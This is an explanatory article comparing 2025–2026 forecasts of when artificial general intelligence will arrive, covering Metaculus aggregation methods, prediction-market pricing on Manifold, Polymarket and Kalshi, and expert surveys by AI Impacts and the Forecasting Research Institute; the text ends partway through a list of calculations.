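# Metaculus AGI forecasts in 2025 compared with prediction markets, expert surveys and AI company leaders

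## The Metaculus question and its dates in 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2025, predictions of its arrival from forecasting sites, betting markets, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies ranged from 2026 to beyond 2050. The dates varied partly because people disagreed about how fast AI is improving, and partly because the sources defined AGI differently, asked different people and used different methods to turn answers into dates.

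One of the most quoted dates for AGI comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that grew out of the work of the scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Anyone can sign up and forecast, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, and the site scores forecasters once a question has an answer. Users state probabilities and the site combines them. Nobody buys or sells anything, so it is not a prediction market. The community has about 15,000 members, according to *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), and Metaculus collects no demographic data on them, so the common remark that they are unusually interested in AI is hard to check.

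### Reading a forecast made of dates

Forecasters answer Metaculus' AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with a range of probabilities rather than a single date. Each uses sliders to draw a curve that spreads 100% of probability over the coming years, and the area under the curve between two dates is the chance that the event falls between them. Adding up the area from the left gives a rising curve, F(t), the chance that the event has happened by date t. The forecast is usually summarized by the median, the date where F reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles, the dates where it reaches 25% and 75%.

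In February 2025 the combined forecast of 1,499 people had a lower quartile of 10 October 2026, a median of 4 April 2030 and an upper quartile of 18 April 2038. This meant a 25% chance of general AI within about twenty months and a 25% chance that it would take more than thirteen years. The distribution had a long right tail. The lower quartile was three and a half years before the median, while the upper quartile was eight years after it, and 1.7% of the probability lay beyond 25 December 2199, where the scale ends.

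A headline that gives only "2030" leaves all of this out. Lopsided curves can also lead people to confuse the single most likely year (the mode) with the median, which comes later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the Washington Post for comparing the group's old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerates how much later the forecast had moved.

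### How 1,800 curves become one

Metaculus calls its combined forecast the community prediction. The documentation from Metaculus gives the recipe. The site keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and gives each the weight

w(n) ∝ e^√n

before combining them. For questions where people submit whole curves, *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes the result as a weighted sum of the individual curves, f = Σ πₘfₘ, where πₘ is the weight of forecaster m. The published median is the median of that blend. If half the crowd expects 2027 and the other half 2045, the blend has two humps and wide quartiles, even if every single forecaster is quite sure.

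Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than old ones. Its documentation gives a rule of thumb that about √N people have to forecast or update to shift the result substantially on a question with N forecasters. For 1,800 forecasters, that is roughly 42. Under the weighting formula, the newest 42 forecasts carry about two fifths of the total weight, the newest 60 carry about half, and the oldest carry almost none. The result therefore responds quickly to news, but also to changes in who is forecasting. The question gained around 300 forecasters between February and late October 2025, and the published figures don't show how much of the movement came from people changing their minds and how much came from new forecasters.

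By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. This does little to remove stale forecasts here, because the question runs from 2020 to 2199 and 10% of that is about eighteen years.

The community prediction does not weight forecasters by skill. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good track records. Retiring it probably reduced accuracy only slightly. On questions that resolved in 2021, the skill-weighted version had a Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction.

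The case for trusting a crowd is that individual errors cancel out, but Metaculus notes that this works only if forecasters don't share a bias. The 442 forecasters in the mpox study did share one, mostly submitting curves with medians below the true figures and overestimating only the number of cases in Canada. Giving recent forecasts more weight doesn't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and there are no past cases of AGI that could reveal such an error.

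### What would settle the question

The date means little without the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when the question closes. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where users bet play money, reproduces them. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio files with human judges. The test is "adversarial": the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine.
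- Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, and only its first attempt at each problem counts.

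The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress on the car. A bundle of specialised programs does not qualify. The wording has varied slightly. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* holds a copy of the page from 15 March 2026 that requires the 90% average on MMLU but omits the 75% floor. This is a slightly looser requirement than before if the Manifold copy preserves the older text.

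The question would resolve if a system publicly demonstrated all four abilities, if its developers stated confidently and credibly that it had them, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decided by majority vote that it did. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system, which may be well before the question resolves.

The robotics requirement makes this definition too strict for anyone who uses "AGI" to mean the ability to do intellectual work. An AI that could do every office job but could not assemble the model Ferrari would not resolve the question. The Turing test could also exclude a very capable commercial system. Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, so a judge could identify one as an AI by asking for something its terms of service forbid.

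In other respects the definition is too loose. It requires neither a project that lasts weeks nor original research, and two of its four conditions are exams with known answers. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a user argued that a rigid system that could not develop new abilities of its own might still pass. The robotics requirement makes the Metaculus date later than a date for AGI in the ordinary sense, while the lack of long projects and research makes it earlier. Nobody knows which effect is larger, or how many forecasters consider the Ferrari task when they make their forecasts.

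Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It requires a system that passes a less demanding Turing test, resolves ambiguous pronouns in the Winograd Schema Challenge, does well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It involves no robot, and a typical college-educated person should find all of its tasks easy, whereas the harder question only requires that at least some humans can do each task.

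In July 2025 Metaculus showed a median of 2 May 2027 for this weaker system, with quartiles at 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030. The median was 19 April 2027 at the end of August and 17 October 2027 in late October. It had been much earlier, at 18 October 2025, when Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, but that day passed with the Metaculus question still open. One Manifold trader bet against an early date because of the Montezuma's Revenge condition and the "unified system" clause. Old and rather arbitrary conditions like these can keep a question open long after the technology has advanced.

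### The dates

The table gives the main question's median at six moments. Two of the readings come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the podcast Rob Wiblin hosts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Date of reading | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Years from reading to median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | not given | July 2031 | not given | 6.5 | Wiblin |
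| February 2025 | 10 Oct 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 18 Apr 2038 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 13 Oct 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 7.6 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | not given | Nov 2033 | not given | 7.8 | Wiblin |
| 15 March 2026 | not given | Sept 2032 | not given | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 6 December 2026 | not given | 15 Apr 2030 | not given | 3.4 | Metaculus |

The two figures for early 2025 are fifteen months apart, although they were recorded at most two months apart. The forecast may really have jumped, since short timelines were spreading at that point and a few dozen new forecasts can move the median, but the two figures alone are not enough to confirm it. By January 2026, the forecast had slipped by two years and four months if counted from Wiblin's July 2031, or by three years and seven months if counted from the February page.

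Between February and October 2025, the crowd's forecast also became less certain, with a wider spread of dates. The lower quartile moved later by two years, the median by a little over three, and the upper quartile by more than seven.

The medians of February 2025 and December 2026 are eleven days apart, but the distance to the median shrank from about five years to under three and a half. A forecaster who had kept the February 2025 curve and learned only that general AI had not arrived by October 2026 would have had to move the median later. The quarter of the probability that fell before October 2026 would have dropped out, and the new median would sit where the old curve reached 62.5%, some years after April 2030. To return to April 2030, the crowd had to become distinctly more optimistic about the pace of progress than it was in February 2025.

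The late October 2025 page gives reason not to read any of these dates too precisely. The weak question's median was then five years and eight months earlier than the main question's, so changing the definition moved the date further than all the revisions of 2025. The same page showed a median of 32.8 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Added to the weak question's median of October 2027, that puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, about three years before the main question's median for general AI. Medians do not strictly add up, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, but it is still hard to believe that all three numbers reflect one coherent view of the future.

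### Why the forecasts lengthened, and what came next

Wiblin's explanation, recorded in January 2026, starts with the excitement over OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers trained such models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. During 2025 it mostly did not. The models got much better at mathematics but could not reliably book a flight. Wiblin also argued that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. That gain is hard to repeat because the world lacks the chips to keep multiplying thinking time. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning was perhaps a millionth as efficient, per unit of computing, as the older method of training models to predict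 text. Even then, Wiblin was not confident in this account, since AI companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

Six months later Wiblin called the episode possibly the "worst-timed thing I've ever published". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he withdrew much of the argument about thinking time. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that AI still cost around 3% as much as a human for the same work, even as tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks. Coding agents had also become useful about a year sooner than he expected, and his timelines shortened by roughly a year.

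He did not withdraw the point about messy work. One of his examples was an AI-managed café in Stockholm whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The Metaculus criteria include no test of this kind, so the main question could resolve even if AI still had this weakness.

The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later during 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from 2032 to January 2035. The project's dates have since moved earlier again, by more than Metaculus's. Its latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives a 35–65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028.

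## Prediction markets on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi

Metaculus forecasters stake only their reputation, while people on prediction markets back their forecasts by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens. In 2025, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi all offered contracts about AGI, but those on Polymarket and Kalshi concerned whether OpenAI would announce it. OpenAI could make that announcement before AGI existed, or AGI could arrive without one.

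### From price to probability

A "Yes" share on Polymarket pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" share does the reverse. Someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects a Yes share to pay 30 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying at 20 cents or selling at 40. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until few traders see a profit in moving it further, so Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) presents a price of 14 cents as a 14% chance.

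Traders who bet more move the price more, and in a thin market one person can move it a long way. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a single bet of 500 mana, the site's play money, took the probability from 23% to 15%. Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana for free.

Users can also buy mana with real money, but they cannot withdraw it, only donate it to charity, according to the research group AI Impacts. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi win and lose dollars, which should give them more reason to correct a bad price. Even so, according to Manifold's page for its copy of the Metaculus question, the site's forecasts are within four percentage points of the true probability on average. That average covers all subjects, so it is little evidence of accuracy on questions that take decades to settle.

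Play-money and real-money markets gave similar probabilities for the one AGI-related event that all three sites covered. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* showed a 12% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. Kalshi showed 15% in April and Polymarket 14% in May. However, only ten people had traded in the Manifold market, and they could have copied the real-money prices.

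### Manifold's ladder of years

A Manifold user called RemNi created a series of markets on whether AGI will arrive before 2026, before 2027 and so on up to 2048. Their shared description, which appears in *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, describes AGI as a system that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", including planning, learning quickly and learning from experience. A market resolves Yes if someone creates such a system and publicly announces it before the deadline.

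In February 2025 the ladder gave a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. These figures imply a 33% chance that AGI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, 10% that it would arrive in 2028, and 43% that it would arrive later or never. If the 10% for 2028 is spread evenly over the year, the median falls in April 2028. Metaculus's median was then around the middle of 2030, about two years later.

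The subtraction works only if the prices are consistent with each other. If "before 2028" cost more than "before 2029", a trader could buy No on the first and Yes on the second and profit whatever happened. This keeps the prices in order, but it doesn't ensure that the gaps between them are sensible. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, one trader pointed out that the series of AGI markets had its median in 2028 while a similar series for superintelligence had its median in 2033, and asked why getting from one to the other should take five years. Another agreed that five years was too long.

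### Do the criteria explain the gap with Metaculus?

The two-year gap between Metaculus and Manifold did not last, although Metaculus still required a robot that can assemble a model car and Manifold's ladder did not. On a straight line between its quartiles, the Metaculus forecast of February 2025 gave roughly a 40% chance of general AI before 2029, against 57% on Manifold. Metaculus gave 25% by October 2028 in late October 2025, and Manifold gave 29% for AGI before 2029 in April 2026. The dates of these readings don't quite match, but most of the 17-point difference had gone. Manifold's looser definition should give an earlier date, but that alone would not explain why the difference shrank. Either Manifold's traders had been more optimistic about AI itself in early 2025, or they had come to expect a stricter reading of their own question.

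Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question uses the same criteria, so it looks like a better test of whether differences in criteria explain why forecasts differ between sites. In April 2025 it showed 2036, about six years later than Metaculus's median, which suggests that criteria are not the only cause.

However, the copy reports an expected value, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability, on a scale that runs to 2100. A small chance of a very late date pulls an average much further than it pulls a median. The quartiles that Metaculus showed in February 2025 illustrate how far. The first three quarters of the probability have their middles at about 2026, 2028.5 and 2034. If dates in the last quarter average 2055, the expected value is

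(2026 + 2028.5 + 2034 + 2055) / 4 ≈ 2036.

A crowd with a median of 2030 could therefore produce exactly the number on the Manifold copy, so the two sites may not have disagreed.

The copy is also too thinly traded to count as independent evidence. It had 23 traders in April 2025 and still had 23 in December. Its estimate was still 2036.04 in December, although Metaculus's median had shifted later by about three years since April. By April 2026 the copy's estimate had risen to 2036.38.

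### When the market's author left

RemNi, who was to decide how the ladder resolved, deleted their account. According to a notice on Manifold, this was discovered in about mid-March 2025. A moderator suggested that the ladder should follow a separate market based on a demanding Turing test. Many traders objected. Some had bet No because they thought RemNi would not accept such a test. One argued that judges would fill the test with trick questions that many humans would also fail. Another argued that the test would settle the question a year or two late because AI companies train their models not to deceive people.

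The moderator's alternative was a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a job done by computer. Critics replied that such a worker might do a programmer's job without learning from experience, which RemNi's description requires. The moderator disclosed a large bet on No.

On 2 November 2025 another moderator added a rule, shown in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, that ties the ladder to a different Manifold market on the specific year of AGI. If that market resolves No for a given year and every earlier one, the matching rung also resolves No. If it resolves Yes, the moderators examine the details. The rung for 2025 had fallen to 1.1% by then. Moderators cannot have settled it as Yes, because AGI before 2026 would also count as AGI before 2027, and the market for AGI before 2027 was still trading at 5% in February 2026.

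Prices for later deadlines also fell. In May 2026 the price was 3% for AGI before 2027, 15% for AGI before 2028 (Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*) and 29% for AGI before 2029. Some decline was expected because a year had passed without AGI. Removing the 14% chance of AGI in 2025 from the February 2025 probabilities and rescaling the rest gives (47 − 14) / 86 = 38% for AGI before 2028 and 50% for AGI before 2029. The actual prices were about 20 points lower.

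Traders disagreed about why the price fell. One blamed fading excitement after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Another noticed that the price of the 2027 market had dropped before o3's release in April 2025. A third thought that people had realised RemNi was gone and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative". The timing fits this last explanation. If it is right, part of the fall reflects a change in who would resolve the market rather than in traders' views about AI. These prices also predate the second half of 2026, when Metaculus's median moved to a date more than two years earlier.

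### Bets on an announcement by OpenAI

Polymarket and Kalshi had the highest AGI-related probabilities for 2025. In February, Polymarket showed 27% and Kalshi 24%. Their contracts paid out if OpenAI announced by the end of the year that it had created AGI, whether or not anyone else agreed.

An announcement could come well before AGI, for instance as marketing, or it could come later or never. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached it. The chance of an announcement was 27% on Polymarket, while the chance of AGI from any developer in 2025 was only 14% on Manifold's ladder. If both prices were right, there was at least a 13% chance of an announcement without AGI as Manifold defined it.

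A sceptic could buy No on Polymarket for 73 cents. If there was no announcement, it paid $1, a return of 37% before fees in under eleven months. A trader who put the chance of an announcement at 10% would expect a return of 23% (0.90 / 0.73 − 1).

OpenAI made no such announcement, and the contract resolved to No. The last trades on Polymarket priced Yes at a tenth of a cent. Trading over the life of the contract totaled about $358,000, a small sum for Polymarket and Kalshi. By comparison, the technology news site The Information reported in late 2025 that nearly $10 million had been bet on OpenAI's latest model.

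Metaculus users were more sceptical, although the comparison comes from later in the year. Their question, RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024), was easier to satisfy because a claim by any leading lab would count. Their forecast was 5% around October 2025 and 1% by late November. A copy of the question in a Metaculus tournament resolved No. None of this proves that 27% was too high in February, because events with a 27% chance fail to happen nearly three times out of four and most of the year had passed by October.

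In the contracts for later years, an announcement of AGI still has higher odds than AGI itself. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of Kalshi's contracts, showed 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The 2027 and 2028 figures are 11 or 12 points above the Manifold ladder's prices in May. Readers who take the listing's title literally will therefore infer too early a date for AGI.

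It may also be hard to decide what counts as an announcement. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) grades Polymarket's contract C for clarity, because the rules allow both OpenAI's own information and a consensus of credible reporting but don't specify what happens if the two conflict. An executive's loose remark in an interview could start such a dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides ambiguous cases at Kalshi, while Polymarket relies on a vote by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Those who vote with the losing side lose their stake, so voters have a reason to predict how the others will vote.

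Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* was a still vaguer market, which stood at 19% in July 2025 with 1,800 traders. Its test for a "hint" drew on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which the two companies then changed. One trader complained that people were now betting on how a moderator would interpret the creator's intentions.

### Why long-dated prices may mislead

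A contract that settles in 2030 ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was 44% in April 2026, so a No share cost about 56 cents and could take 3.7 years to pay. At 4% interest, 56 cents in a savings account would grow to about 65 cents over that time. Buying No therefore makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of an announcement below 35%. By the same arithmetic, buying Yes makes sense only above 51%. Anyone in between does better not to trade, even if they think the price is wrong by several points.

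Traders can sell before a market settles instead of waiting for the payout. Polymarket allows this at any time, and a person who bought No on "before 2029" on Manifold at 43% in February 2025 could have sold it at 71% in April 2026, a gain of 65%. But selling early works only if other traders change their minds in time, so it rewards guessing their future opinions as well as guessing when AGI will come. An exchange can deal with the wait more directly by paying interest on money held in contracts.

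AGI might also make the winnings worthless. A trader in the comments on Manifold argued that the only reasonable bet was No, because "we're all done for anyways" if AGI arrives and there would be no point in having mana. The argument doesn't require a catastrophe, since money could simply matter less in a very rich world. Suppose AGI has probability p and a dollar after AGI is worth a fraction v of a dollar without it. A Yes share is then worth buying only below the price

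c = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

With p = 50% and v = 0.5, that is 33 cents. If every trader believed the chance was 50%, the market would show about 33%, and the dates it implied would be later than the traders expected.

Another trader answered that people would still be "alive and ok for quite some time" after AGI. Metaculus users mostly agree about survival. In October 2026, they gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, and their median forecast for average annual growth in world output five years after AGI was 7.4%. Such growth would make an extra dollar less valuable to many people, but not worthless. The problem is also much smaller for the OpenAI contracts, because the company could announce AGI in an otherwise ordinary week and winners could spend their money the next day.

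### The AGI Timelines Dashboard

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, a website, combines several of these forecasts into one date. One of them is Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI first passes a demanding Turing test. The market's expected year moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2034 in May. Total trading grew from about 970,000 to 980,000 mana over the same period, so trading equal to around 1% of the market's lifetime volume shifted the date by three years.

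Combining sources can cancel out accidents like this one if their errors are independent, but here they are not. The description of *AGI When?* sends traders to Metaculus for the testing criteria and cites a Metaculus median of July 2028, so a mistake on one site can easily spread to the other.

Averaging forecasts also hides differences in what they describe. Some require a machine only to pass for human in conversation, while others also require it to build a model car, and some give an expected year while others give a median. In late October 2025, Metaculus's median was October 2027 for weak general AI and June 2033 for full general AI. The average of those dates, August 2030, does not estimate when either system will arrive.

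## Surveys of AI researchers and the estimates of Epoch AI

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus or trade on Manifold, regardless of how much they know about AI, while surveys of researchers go only to people the organizers select. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For most of 2025, the latest published results were from October 2023.

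### Whom AI Impacts asked, and how

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 92% of them and wrote to about 20,000 people, offering $50 for taking part. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

The survey used the terms "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labour" instead of AGI. HLMI, which 1,714 of the respondents were asked about, arrives when machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour, which 774 were asked about, arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern whether automation is feasible, not whether companies have adopted it, and both exclude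 work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

AI Impacts asked each question in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for full automation). The table shows the median raw answers from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

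| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name dates typically put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those asked to name probabilities for given years typically put it 40 years away. The two groups came from the same population and differed only in how the question was framed. In all three surveys up to 2023, asking for probabilities produced later dates.

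### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplied three pairs of a time t and a probability p. AI Impacts fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions. It chose the curve Gᵢ for person i that made the squared errors, Σ(p − Gᵢ(t))², as small as possible. It then averaged everyone's curves at each date:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ Gᵢ(t)

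The headline date is when F reaches 50%. Metaculus combines its forecasters' curves in much the same way, but it gives recent forecasts more weight, while AI Impacts weights all respondents equally.

A few people gave enormous numbers, so averaging the dates themselves would not work. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of full automation was about a million years.

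A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly and found that the combined forecast hardly changed.

### Two milestones, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey's results. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave a 10% chance of the full automation of labour by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

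The two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every survey since 2016, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

They suggest some possible causes. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That should bring the HLMI date forward, but it could explain a gap of decades only if respondents thought a major disruption quite likely. The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they answered,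 whereas people answering the HLMI question were not prompted to think of one.

A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggests another explanation, that people read "task" as something bounded and self-contained. A machine could then outperform people at every task and still be unable to do parts of a job that nobody would call a task, such as noticing what needs doing. The survey gave no guidance on how to read the word. If the commenter is right, the 2047 date is for something less than AGI in the ordinary sense.

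Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it and extrapolating that rate of progress. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. It assumed that progress would not speed up, although 60% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their career and 17% said the first half.

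The choice of milestone moved the researchers' date by 69 years. Their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was only 14 to 17 years later than the Metaculus medians from February to October 2025, so anyone who contrasts "experts" with "forecasters" has to say which expert date they mean.

### The reanalysis

In a report that AI Impacts published in December 2024, Tom Adamczewski argued that the HLMI and full-automation milestones are two wordings of one question and that a headline figure should combine them. He gave the two sets of answers equal weight and, at each date, took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean.

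| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The combined median of 2073 is no more reliable than the dates it replaces. It depends on weighting the two questions equally, and nobody was asked the combined question. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that combining them was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, which produces a narrower curve, so his 80% date is earlier than both original 80% dates even though his 20% date is later than the original 20% date for HLMI.

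He was more confident that summaries should show how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter gave less than a 1% chance that full automation of tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Estimates for full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. When answers split this way, an average of around 50% matches the views of few respondents. The narrow band on the survey's published charts can hide this disagreement because it shows only how precisely AI Impacts measured the average.

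Adamczewski also checked which date other writers used. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported a date for at least one of the milestones. Six of those gave only the date for HLMI, and none gave only the date for full automation. The survey is therefore known for predicting human-level AI around 2047 partly because writers quoted it selectively.

### Who answered

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, since researchers unconcerned about AI's risks might not have opened it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that an analysis of 199 surveys had found a median response rate of 26%, but that only about 10% would be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention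 risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the questions.

Survey respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is evidence against the charge that worried researchers inflated the risk figures, but it doesn't show whether the forecast dates are biased.

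Known differences between people who responded and those who didn't have only a modest effect on the forecast dates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The results could also be biased toward earlier dates, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

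Grace calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" across question wordings and says that people should treat them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

### Old answers in new comparisons

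*Thousands of AI Authors* circulated as a preprint from January 2024 but appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* only in October 2025. PYMNTS reported in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* that researchers had released the survey "this month", although the respondents had answered two years earlier, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

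The gap between the 2047 date and a live Metaculus median from 2025 therefore reflects both a difference between groups and a change in forecasts over time, which can be large. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The full-automation date moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. The four venues added in the 2023 survey do not seem to explain the change, since respondents from the new and old venues had similar opinions.

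When AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* in July 2025, Grace replied that AI Impacts' 2024 results should be out soon. They have since appeared as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests that researchers' expected dates moved earlier again. If so, comparisons made in 2025 that used 2047 overstated the gap between researchers and the forecasting sites.

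### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, started a more frequent survey in mid-2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It questions computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results.

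The 2025 rounds asked mostly about AI's effects and about particular achievements. The median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Opinions on specific achievements varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

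The panel's closest question to an AGI forecast in 2025 described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. It asked what share of the panel would say, when the time came, that the world most resembled each scenario. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid one. The institute at first presented such answers as probabilities, and critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to judge it rapid, would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

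The panel's first AGI dates came from a survey in April and May 2026, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
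- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This question also involved a vote, but panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

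Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. To remove the assumption, multiply by the chance that it does. For the experts:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

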